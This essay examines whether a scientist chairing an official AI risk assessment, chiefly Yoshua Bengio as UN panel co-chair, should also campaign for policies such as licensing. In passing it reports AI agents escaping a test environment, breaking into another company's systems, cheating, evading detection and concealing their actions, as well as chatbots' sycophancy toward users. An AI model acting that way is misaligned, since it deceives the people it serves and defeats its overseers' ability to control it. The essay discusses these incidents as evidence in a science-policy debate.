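Those who would let chairs campaign can answer that a panel's neutrality comes from its procedures. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from a scholarly society for the social study of science, describes honest brokers as "more often organizations than people". In Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript*, Pielke similarly rejected the idea that scientists can swap a scientific hat for a political one. He said that people find it very difficult to step outside their own values, and that institutions and procedures exist to do this for them. On this view, 40 experts who disagree can produce a neutral report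 even though none of them is neutral. Bengio's example of the IPCC also fits, because the wrangling was over the text of a summary, which a chair's speech elsewhere would not change.

But Pielke was stricter about people who chair advisory bodies. Leon Kass, a scholar at the University of Chicago, chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005. While chairman, he helped write a conservative agenda for Bush's second term, which called for bans on some biotechnology. Kass said this work was independent of his role as chairman and that the group behind it used no federal resources. But Pielke wrote in 2006 that Kass was using the chairmanship as a political resource, and that it had become hard to tell whether the council existed to advise the president or to promote his agenda. He made much the same criticism of the IPCC's chairman.

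Pielke warned readers not to judge such cases by whether they liked the policy. RealClimate (2024), a website run by climate scientists, published a related complaint from the other side of the argument, that critics often attack a scientist for advocating at all so that they need not say which values they reject. Anyone who thinks Kass should have stayed out of the campaign to restrict cloning needs a reason to treat Bengio differently. One possible reason is that Kass was helping one party's president, whereas Bengio has allies across party lines. The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported that the signatories of the superintelligence statement included Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That answers the charge of partisanship, but governments still disagree about the policies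 Bengio supports.

The case against campaigning chairs relies heavily on how audiences hear them. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists and science communicators in the United States and Britain. Some said that audiences treated them as authorities even when they stressed that they were speaking as citizens. One pointed out that reporters had not picked the scientist at random off the street. These are scientists' impressions of their audiences, and the interviews date from 2018. But a chair faces a greater difficulty, because the title adds authority. Official documents can blur the roles further. The panel's own press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), carried Ressa's warning that on the present trajectory "humanity will fail to realize the gains" AI promises. A reader could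 take that as the panel's finding or as her own judgement.

Some interviewees also thought that scientists abuse their authority when they present themselves as experts outside their field, because lay audiences cannot tell where their expertise ends. Bengio is an authority on how AI systems learn and fail, but judging whether a licensing agency could recruit enough inspectors, or would protect large companies from smaller rivals, also takes expertise in economics and law.

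Even when a chair is open about his campaigning, a government may doubt his advice. It already knows which policy he prefers and may suspect him of steering the evidence towards it. Pielke told the podcast that he would similarly question whether a doctor who greeted him by praising a favourite drug was serving his interests. He compared such doubts to worries about advisers' financial ties. When 32 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted on whether the painkiller Bextra should stay on sale, ten of them had consulted for the makers of Bextra or similar drugs. Nine of the ten voted to keep it. The others voted 12 to 8 to withdraw it, so the ten changed the result. Companies may have hired experts who already thought the drugs safe, but the vote looked bad either way. Thomas Mills, whom Pielke quotes, concluded that informing and advocating are roles that "cannot be credibly played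 by one person".

That suspicion would also affect scientists who do not campaign. In an undated talk, Lackey warned that scientists collectively risk being seen as one more advocacy group. Similarly, the other members of the UN panel could lose influence because of a colleague's speeches, which they may disagree with. This seems the best argument for asking more of a chair than of an ordinary member. It depends on whether audiences trust campaigning scientists less, and Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, describe the evidence on such a loss of trust as thin.

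Asking a chair to stop campaigning would end the confusion over whose proposals he is making, but it would not remove the suspicion that he is steering the assessment. Bengio had signed three open letters before Britain appointed him, and governments would remember them. To avoid any such suspicion, they would have to choose someone with no known opinion, which would rule out many of the people who have thought hardest about the subject.

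### If the experts keep quiet

The main objection to separating the two roles is that it silences the people who know most. Several of the scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed felt a duty to warn the public. One compared a silent scientist to a doctor who does not tell a patient about a cancer. Another stayed out of the debate and was then accused of implicitly supporting the other side. Many younger interviewees wanted to advocate more but feared for their careers, so a stricter norm of separation might mostly quiet people who already say little.

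If scientists withdrew from advocacy, other advocates would still talk to officials. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith recalled asking two staff directors of a congressional science committee, one Republican and one Democrat, whom they consulted most often for scientific advice. Both directors, speaking at a 2003 conference in Washington, named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists respond quickly, set out both sides, and would ruin their reputations by giving false information. Two officials are a small sample, but if their habits are typical, a scientist who withdraws gives more influence to corporate lobbyists.

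Defenders of separation can reply that the rule need not silence anyone completely. It would bind the chair of an assessment and leave Hinton, Russell and thousands of other researchers free to campaign. The chair could still describe dangers and correct people who misuse the findings, which Lackey thinks scientists have a responsibility to do. Bengio could have told the Security Council how the AI agents escaped, why tests miss dangerous abilities, and what licensing would probably achieve compared with audits or insurance, as long as he didn't say which of the three he wanted.

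For that to work, somebody has to prepare the comparison, and neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has yet set out policy options in that much detail. The restriction could also last a long time. Britain chose Bengio to lead the Safety Report in November 2023, so by his Security Council speech in September 2026 he would have had to keep his views on licensing to himself for almost three years. A scientist who believed licences were urgent might reasonably refuse the job on those terms.

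## The case for letting one scientist do both openly

Governments could spare scientists that choice by letting those who chair assessments also campaign, provided they do it openly. People who hold this view mostly share Pielke's dislike of stealth advocacy. They think the harm comes from hiding a preference, so they would let a scientist lead an official review if he says plainly what he wants and why.

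### Bengio's answer on climate change

Bengio defended a version of this view at the United Nations press conference on 1 July 2026. The Agence France-Presse reporter had said that the IPCC also began by explaining the science, "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since told governments what to do, then asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations would be limited in the same way.

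Bengio noted that the UN divides the work between the panel and the Global Dialogue. He said scientists "have to get involved" in policy, but that he and Ressa do so outside the UN. On this account, one person may both assess evidence and campaign, but in different places.

The comparison with the IPCC is weaker than it sounds, since a government that ignored a description of warming could have ignored a recommendation too. Bengio explained why the panel should not recommend policies and why scientists should discuss them, but he did not explain why the panel's leader should be one of those scientists.

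Ressa had given a better reason earlier in the press conference, apparently without meaning to, when she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty scientists had to agree on the text, and the findings they disputed most needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report contains only what all of them accept. A co-chair who thinks the danger is greater cannot say so in the report. If he may not say so elsewhere, the public loses the opinion of someone who knows the evidence unusually well.

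### The rights of a citizen

People do not give up their rights as citizens when they become scientists. In a speech reported in Alvarez's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, said scientists should be free to advocate anything they want "as long as it's absolutely clear that they speak for themselves". He added that they have the right to advocate nothing.

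Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, argue that this right is also a duty. They reason that working out and promoting good policy is valuable to society, that good citizens ought to do this work as well as they can, and that scientists ought to be good citizens. Advocacy may conflict with part of a scientist's job, but they think the conflict is seldom serious enough to override the duty.

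They define advocacy broadly enough to include even assessing a policy. A panel that compared licensing with audits and recommended neither would be advocating by their definition, so some of what they defend is what Pielke calls honest brokering.

They also accept that scientific duties sometimes come first, and chairing an assessment seems to be one of those times. A judge can vote but does not campaign about a case she is hearing, a limit she accepted when she took the post. Co-chairing a UN panel can come with a similar limit, since nobody has a right to the position.

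Nelson and Vucetich answer the worry about credibility by saying that if a scientist behaves in a trustworthy way and someone still refuses to trust him, the person who refuses is to blame. This is fair to the scientist, but the UN created the panel so that governments would use its findings. If a government ignores those findings because of Bengio's speeches, the panel has failed with that government, even if the government is being unreasonable.

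### A duty to warn

Scientists who discover a danger have a stronger reason to speak. Oreskes, a historian of science who began as a geologist, argues in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* (2020) that they are sentinels for threats that ordinary people could not otherwise know about. She points out that taxpayers fund most basic research in the United States, so the public is in effect the scientists' client, and scientists owe it "a duty to warn".

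Oreskes's main example is Sherwood Rowland, a chemist who helped discover that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer and then campaigned to control them. She imagines a world in which he and his colleagues had published only in scientific journals. Fifty years later, doctors see skin cancer and cataracts soaring, and farmers lose crops and livestock. A commission finds the old prediction in the literature, but too late to repair the damage. Oreskes concludes that scientists must give such warnings because "there is no one else who can".

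Bengio bases his duty to speak on his influence, whereas Rowland's came from knowing something the public did not. While chairing the Safety Report, Bengio told Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI*, that he felt this duty because recognition for his research had given his voice some impact. By September 2026 the public had heard many warnings about AI. Two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said that it could wipe out humanity, according to Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, a Chinese newspaper report. Bengio could also warn people as co-chair, and he did. His duty therefore gives him a reason to speak in his own name mainly when he thinks the panel's agreed minimum understates the danger.

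A duty to warn is also different from a duty to propose a remedy. Oreskes expects the public to ask a sentinel what to do, and she thinks scientists should usually pass that question to other experts. They should keep to their "proximate expertise", meaning subjects close enough to their own for their knowledge to be relevant. As a geologist, she would comment on storing carbon dioxide underground but not on systems for pricing carbon. By the same test, Bengio would comment on how to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour but leave compulsory insurance to insurance experts.

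Rowland also went beyond warning. He thought the remedy was obvious, because one group of chemicals caused the problem and governments could control those chemicals. With AI, the remedy does not follow so directly from the cause. Two researchers can agree that AI agents might escape control and still disagree about whether to license developers, audit them or stop their work.

### Being effective and being honest

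In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who warn the public face a "double ethical bind". They must include all their doubts and caveats as scientists, he said, but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster. That takes public support and a lot of media coverage, which pushes them towards simple, dramatic statements with few doubts. He thought no formula could resolve this. Each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

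Critics often quoted the remark without its last sentence. In 1996 Julian Simon, who thought environmentalists' forecasts were far too gloomy, attributed to Schneider the view that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", a phrase Schneider had never used. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites and had never recommended exaggeration. The harsher reading is understandable, because he did say that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios", but he also proposed ways around the problem that would make little sense if he favoured exaggeration.

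He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He wanted scientists to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He also wanted them to tell audiences that "what to do" is a choice about values, while what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions.

Bengio's favourite metaphor follows the first recommendation well. He told the Security Council that humanity's situation was like speeding blindly into dense fog in a car, with his children and grandson beside him. The passengers may be in great danger, and nobody can see what lies ahead. But the image also implies that the driver should brake, and Bengio drew that conclusion when he used it with Turner: "slow down if you're not sure". Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might prefer to picture an ambulance, whose driver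 has a reason to keep going. The fog metaphor conveys uncertainty but blurs Schneider's distinction between what might happen and what to do about it.

### An opinion everyone already knows

Defenders of the dual role also argue that hiding an opinion misleads people more than stating it. Schmidt's *Science is not value free* (RealClimate, 2024) describes advocacy as the result of combining scientific knowledge with values. Every scientist has values, and an opponent who discovers hidden ones can dismiss the scientist's work as tainted. Scientists who state their values do not have to defend an ideal of value-free science that nobody meets.

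Bengio is open about doing both kinds of work. When TIME (2024) asked him about moving from "pure science" towards policy advocacy, he said he was still doing science but also spent a lot of time on regulation and on talking to governments. If he had stopped discussing policy after his appointment, governments would have had to guess whether he still favoured licensing. Because he says that he does, a sceptical official knows which parts of an assessment to check most carefully.

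A scientist's silence is weak evidence of impartiality. In his October 2026 essay to AI researchers, Bengio admitted that for a long time he had played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning". By his own account, his judgement was biased before he had campaigned for anything. His critics can also use the admission to argue that his campaign might now bias him as his research once did.

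But a chair can disclose an opinion without campaigning for it. Medical researchers list payments from drug companies at the end of a paper, and a chair could similarly write in a preface that he favours licensing, then leave others to argue for it. The case against hiding an opinion supports that disclosure, but it does not show that he should also promote licensing at the Security Council.

### What openness requires

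An open advocate should say which role he is speaking in, separate findings from value judgements, and state how uncertain the findings are. Nelson and Vucetich suggest a method for the second of these: write out the case for a policy as premises and a conclusion. The case for licensing might look like this:

1. AI agents have escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.
2. Nobody yet has a technical guarantee that AI will follow instructions.
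3. Requiring licences would make developers build safer systems.
4. Avoiding a possible catastrophe is worth a delay in useful products.
5. Governments should therefore license frontier AI.

The first two premises are findings, the third is a prediction about how companies would respond to a law, and the fourth is a value judgement. A minister who rejects the conclusion can say which premise she doubts.

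Schneider wanted any scientist who gives a probability to say whether it is objective or a personal judgement, and what it is based on. Bengio did something similar at a UN event on 21 September 2026. According to Chen, he separated what scientists know about AI risk from what they can only reasonably infer, and said that experts still disagree about the inferences.

Audiences also need to know a speaker's interests and motives. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Bengio doesn't stand to gain as an owner would. But he told the Council only that he was working on AI that stays under human control, without naming LawZero or its funders. He has been more open about his motives. In a talk,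 *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that love for his children had made him change direction, and then began summarising the Safety Report, which he described as a project he had led.

Garrard et al. (2016) warn in *Beyond advocacy* that guidelines for scientists who advocate can set impossible standards and treat facts and values as more separate than they are. Nobody could label every sentence of a speech as fact or value, but Bengio could have told the Council in one sentence that he was speaking for himself and that the UN panel makes no recommendations.

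### Nine sentences from the speech

The climate scientist Simon Donner suggested in 2014 that science and advocacy are opposite ends of a continuum. His idea suits speeches better than Pielke's four roles, because a speaker can move along the continuum from one sentence to the next. Bengio did this near the start of his Security Council speech, in a nine-sentence passage paraphrased here in order.

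| What Bengio said | Kind of statement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people doubt AI companies' warnings and suspect a marketing stunt | Factual claim | Opinion surveys |
| The distrust is understandable, but many independent experts have confirmed how the AI agents behaved | Factual claim | The experts' reports |
| The dangers are real and imminent | Factual claim and forecast | Evidence of harm so far; only time for "imminent" |
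| The future is uncertain, but the risks are extraordinarily severe | Statement of uncertainty and value judgement | Research on possible harms, in part |
| People should not accept that companies are trapped in a race | Proposal | Nothing by itself; it depends on the claims around it |
| The race results from the companies' own choices | Factual claim about causes | Research on competition between companies and countries |
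| Everyone loses the race | Forecast and value judgement | Later events, and agreement on what counts as losing |
| Companies have said they would slow down if they could | Factual claim | The companies' statements |
| They can slow down | Factual claim | Research on investors, rivals and competition law |

The experts' confirmation belongs near the scientific end of the continuum, and the advice to reject the companies' excuse near the other end. The last sentence is harder to place. "They can" is a factual claim, but Bengio's proximate expertise doesn't cover whether a company could slow down without losing its investors or its market. He stated it more flatly than anything else in the passage, and he spent half a sentence acknowledging that the future is "uncertain and debated."

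Bengio also left out a finding that weakened his case. Two days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had drawn two lessons from the Hugging Face incident. Its "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities. Its graver concern was that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Bengio told the Council about agents that cheated and evaded detection, but did not mention the overlooked security practices. As Schneider argued about soundbites, a short speech cannot include everything, but ambassadors who knew that people had neglected basic precautions might have asked whether better ones would be enough.

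The panel's announcement and the speech also overlapped, which made the two roles harder to tell apart. In the announcement, panel member Qinghua Lu said that aviation and medicine had learned to manage risk through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. In his speech, Bengio cited the same two industries and asked the Council for incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as well as licences and insurance.

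### When the label gets lost

Even a careful speaker cannot make reporters repeat a disclaimer. Tamsin Edwards, a British climate researcher whom Alvarez cites, warns that audiences routinely ignore scientists when they say they are only giving an opinion.

News coverage of the UN event on 21 September is an example. Several panel members had criticised apocalyptic talk about AI, and Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* attributed the warning to experts. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) ran a story from the same news agency, but its headline attributed the warning to the "UN AI Panel". The panel's own publication that day was its brief on the Hugging Face incident, and the announcement of the brief described the traditional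 model of safeguarding as "unravelling". Readers who saw only the Deccan Chronicle headline would have got nearly the opposite impression of the panel's view.

Headlines can also leave out a speaker's post. The Korea Times called Bengio an "AI pioneer" in September, and CBS News did the same in November in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. By luck, neither headline linked the panel to his opinions.

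Defenders of the dual role can fairly answer that a ban on campaigning would not have prevented the Deccan Chronicle's mistake, because the panel members were discussing their own subject and weren't advocating any policy. A disclaimer in a speech also helps diplomats, who can read the full text, even if the public never hears about the disclaimer.

It is harder to justify putting a campaigning scientist in charge of the assessment. Oreskes reports that some of Rowland's colleagues wanted to exclude him from ozone assessments because of his activism, although the panels sometimes included scientists from industry. Rowland knew as much about ozone as anyone, so leaving him out would have made the assessments worse. That is a good reason to let a campaigner contribute, but a panel can use a member's knowledge without having him represent it in public. When a reporter asked Susan Solomon, who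 co-chaired the IPCC's 2007 scientific assessment, what should follow from the findings, she replied that "it's not my role to try to communicate what should be done". Bengio's supporters would have to explain why the UN panel needs him as co-chair rather than as one of its other 38 members.

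## The case that no assessment is neutral

Many philosophers and sociologists of science doubt that any assessment panel can be neutral. They accept that assessors can tell the truth and avoid recommending laws. But assessors also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which risks to cover and how to define their subject, and these scholars argue that nobody can do that without relying on values. If they are right, the UN panel would not be neutral even with a co-chair who had never campaigned. That co-chair would also bring values to the work, and readers would know less about what they were.

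### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. That is an ethical judgment, and the scientist has to make it to decide whether to accept the hypothesis.

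Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Another pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three examinations produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree and resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

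A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer will miss few real tumours but may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may then pay for needless rules. Dismissing every doubtful growth puts the public at risk instead. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the livers of rats given the higher doses were visibly damaged.

In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas limits how values may influence a scientist's conclusions. She allows them an "indirect" role in deciding how much evidence to demand, but rules out a "direct" role, in which they would be a reason to believe the claim itself. A pathologist who worries about public health may ask for strong proof that a growth is harmless, but her wish for stricter rules is not a reason to call it cancer.

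The dioxin case also shows that values can have limited influence. In all three tumour counts, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than untreated rats, and rats on the lowest dose did not. The pathologists' judgements affected how dangerous dioxin looked, but no plausible set of values would have made the high doses look safe.

### When to act on a warning

A calculation shows how values affect the way a government should respond to a warning. Suppose scientists put the probability that a danger is real at *p*, and the government can either act or wait. The table shows the loss from each mistake, counting the right choice as zero.

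| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 0 | *F* |
| **Wait** | *M* | 0 |

*F* is the harm from a false alarm, such as the loss of useful products to a needless rule. *M* is the harm that action would have prevented when a danger is missed.

If the government acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it has made a mistake only if the danger is not real. If it waits, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. It should act when waiting costs more:

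*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the government should act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, *M* equals *F* and the threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the threshold is *F*/10*F*, or 10%. Suppose scientists tell two ministers there is a 20% chance that a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Both ministers accept the estimate, but the one who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait, and the one who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad should act.

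The formula assumes that a government decides once and that its action works. In practice, a government can often wait for more evidence or pass a rule that it can later repeal, and either option changes the costs. Rules can also fail. At a session on the Safety Report in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, warned that badly targeted rules could make citizens believe the government had protected them when it had not (transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). *M* counts only the harm that action would prevent, so a law that prevents only half the expected amount halves *M*. The second minister's threshold would then rise from 10% to about 18%, and she would only just act on a 20% chance of danger.

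### The evidence dilemma

Both AI assessments use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding before the evidence is in. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures (*F* in the formula), while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable (*M*).

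In the executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel wrote that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it might be too late to use it. Only in a later chapter did the panel add that governments acting now would do so with too little scientific grounding. An official who read only the summary would have learned about the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too early.

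Some researchers think that officials already demand too much evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to find out more about the risks. The formula supports requirements of this kind, such as incident reporting, if they cost companies little, because *F* is then small and even an unlikely danger justifies them. Casper also helped write the Safety Report's second edition, so Bengio is not the only contributor who has argued publicly for a kind of regulation.

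At the New Delhi session, Bengio set a very high standard of evidence, saying that scientists writing for policymakers "should not make a claim that could be false". Even this standard is not neutral, because a panel that applied it strictly would in effect treat a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed danger. It would publish few false alarms but leave out many real dangers that it could not yet prove.

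As a campaigner, Bengio weighs the mistakes the other way, since he wants governments to license AI before anyone has proved that a catastrophe is coming. The two positions are compatible because the mistakes have different consequences in each setting. A false statement in an assessment could discredit the whole panel, while a needless licence would mainly delay some products. If he followed his rule for the reports, they would tend to understate the dangers, which makes it harder to argue that his fears must have led him to exaggerate in them.

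### Reporting the odds and leaving the choice to others

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin answered Rudner by saying that the people who use science should weigh the consequences of error. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) explains how scientists could leave that to the users. They can say that the chance that an AI model is dangerous is between 10% and 30%, or that they cannot rule the danger out if they cannot justify any number, instead of declaring that the model is or isn't dangerous. With enough qualifications, nobody could reasonably doubt the claim, whatever they thought of *F* and *M*. Betz's example of good practice is the IPCC, whose authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. On this view, a panel could follow Bengio's rule and still include unproven dangers by describing them as possibilities.

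Rudner had already considered part of this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and the evidence for that may be weak too. Betz can answer that the scientist should give a wider range, but wide ranges are less useful. If the panel says the chance is between 5% and 60%, it cannot tell either minister what to do, because both their thresholds fall inside the range.

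Scientists also have to put their results in a form that officials can use, and Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that this forces advisers to make value judgements. An IPCC author may call an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. If her best estimate is roughly two in three, she has to decide whether to use the word, and readers may take the outcome more seriously if she does. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, similarly objects that the IPCC's authors still have to "translate" their claims.

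Douglas's dioxin slides are even harder for Betz to answer, because the pathologists decided which growths to count before anyone calculated a probability. AI researchers make a similar judgment when they decide whether a model's misleading answer was deception or a mistake. They could publish how often graders disagreed, but a minister who hears that models deceived testers in 12% of trials will rarely learn how many of those trials were borderline.

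Even so, scientists who follow Betz's advice leave more of the decision to the government. A minister who hears that the chance is about 20% can apply her own threshold. If the panel tells her only that the evidence is insufficient, she has to accept the panel's threshold.

### Who decides what counts as science

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, examined scientific advisers to US regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that scientists and officials negotiated the line between science and policy case by case. Where they drew it affected who had the authority to answer a question, because questions that everyone called scientific went to the scientists. Jasanoff still saw value in the advice, which in her account often held up best when scientists and officials worked out the line together.

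The UN panel had to draw such a line. On the day it released its preliminary report, Bengio told reporters that the panel could not say whether an international body should examine new AI models. But the panel wrote in the report that "a balanced approach" to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary standards. It also wrote that companies, governments and scientists needed a more sustained forum for discussion, and that a UN platform was "one promising option". Somebody on the panel must have thought it acceptable to praise a forum but not to endorse an inspector. A government that wanted only voluntary standards, or wanted to keep the UN out of governance, could fairly call both statements recommendations.

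Governments have their own reasons to want a say in where the line goes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that a panel can lose its scientific credibility if governments are too involved, but that governments may find the results irrelevant if they have no part in the work.

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that nature is complicated enough to supply sound facts for many political positions. Researchers in different fields study different parts of a problem, and each side can pick the field that suits it. More and better research may therefore give both sides more to cite without settling the argument. Sarewitz thought that people should first argue openly about their values, then use science to work out how to get what they had agreed on.

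The UN panel's evidence on jobs shows how this could happen with AI. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Supporters of new protections for workers can cite the first result and opponents the second, without misquoting either. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not settle how much a government should spend on protecting young programmers.

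Laws can make disputes over facts worse. In The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler pointed out that under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers health automatically triggers regulation. Anyone who dislikes the regulation therefore has a reason to attack the finding. An AI law that required licences whenever a scientific panel found a model dangerous would have the same effect, and the panel's chair would face much more pressure.

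### What the UN panel calls AI

Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the UN panel took a political position when it defined AI. He traced the definition through earlier official documents. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored the idea of design in its 2024 AI Act, but the UN panel left it out again and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act".

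Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", because the description leaves out the people who build AI. His example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The panel wrote that chatbots had developed it. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the tendency through training, and that executives released the products anyway. The wording affects policy, because a government may order more tests if it sees sycophancy as something chatbots do, but make the company pay for the harm if it sees sycophancy as the company's choice.

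Salvaggio's criticism of the definition is sound, but the panel did not hide the role of companies as thoroughly as he suggests. It wrote that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. He quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, though he thinks the rest of the report undermines it. In September the panel also attributed the Hugging Face incident partly to people who had overlooked basic security practices.

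Salvaggio also sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the definition. The evidence for this is weak, since 40 experts wrote the report and the OECD had removed the human-defined objectives three years earlier. A definition that put companies first would not be neutral either. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wants the panel's central finding to be about the ownership and business model of large technology companies, which would favour some policies over others, as the present wording does. Salvaggio's suggestion is more modest. He wants the AI panel to state who makes AI as plainly as the IPCC states that human activity causes global warming.

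Assessors also have to choose which risks to cover. The first edition of the Safety Report included bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. For the second, Bengio and colleagues dropped these four and narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. They explained that careful analysis was especially useful where uncertainty was high, and that the UN panel could cover the broader concerns. This division of labour was sensible, but an artist whose work companies have used without permission might object that they dropped her problem and kept loss of control, which Bengio campaigns about.

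The narrower edition still covers jobs and human autonomy, so it isn't limited to catastrophes. Assessors don't make all the choices about scope themselves. The UN panel leaves out military AI because the General Assembly told it to, and therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, even though its co-chair addressed the Security Council on AI and international security.

### Mapmakers and thoughtful partisans

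If assessors cannot keep values out of their work, they can still disclose them. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a way to do this in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They compare assessors to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Assessors would set out several policy paths, with the goals, means and likely side effects of each. They would also state the values behind each path and consult people who hold different values.

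Edenhofer and Kowarsch go further than Pielke's honest broker, because they expect people to revise their goals as they learn the drawbacks of the means. A minister might want every powerful AI model licensed, then learn that licences would delay medical tools by two years and decide to accept slightly more risk. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like*, likewise wants advisers to identify social values as separate premises, because society should choose them. An adviser could tell the minister that licensing makes sense if she thinks a missed danger is nine times worse than a false alarm, but not if she thinks they are equally bad.

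Scientists who only lay out policy options still have to choose which ones to include. Many of the IPCC's pathways for limiting warming relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Critics argued that this made largely untested technology look like a dependable option. An assessment of AI policy that left out a pause, or left out doing nothing, would also influence ministers through its choice of options.

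Bengio would like someone to draw such a map. At the New Delhi session, he said a step was missing between the Safety Report and political decisions. In that step, natural scientists, economists and social scientists could set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and describe the expected consequences of each without recommending one. Digital Watch's summary also credits the idea to Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and former White House science official, but in the transcript she replied by discussing standards for testing AI. Earlier in the session she had praised the report for staying within its mandate, while noting that its sections end with "some nods to policy".

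Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, doubted that experts could be neutral. Taylor Dotson explains in his essay for 4S that Lindblom thought no expert had enough time, information or detachment to identify the policy that best served the public. He preferred the "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving particular interests but tries to help opposing groups solve a problem together. Unlike an issue advocate, a thoughtful partisan may promote a second-best policy because enough people can accept it.

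Dotson's example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Companies there pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find safer, affordable substitutes. The scientists' aim of reducing toxic chemical use is openly partisan, but they do not need to win an argument about exactly how dangerous each chemical is. Some companies that had opposed the policy came to support safer chemicals.

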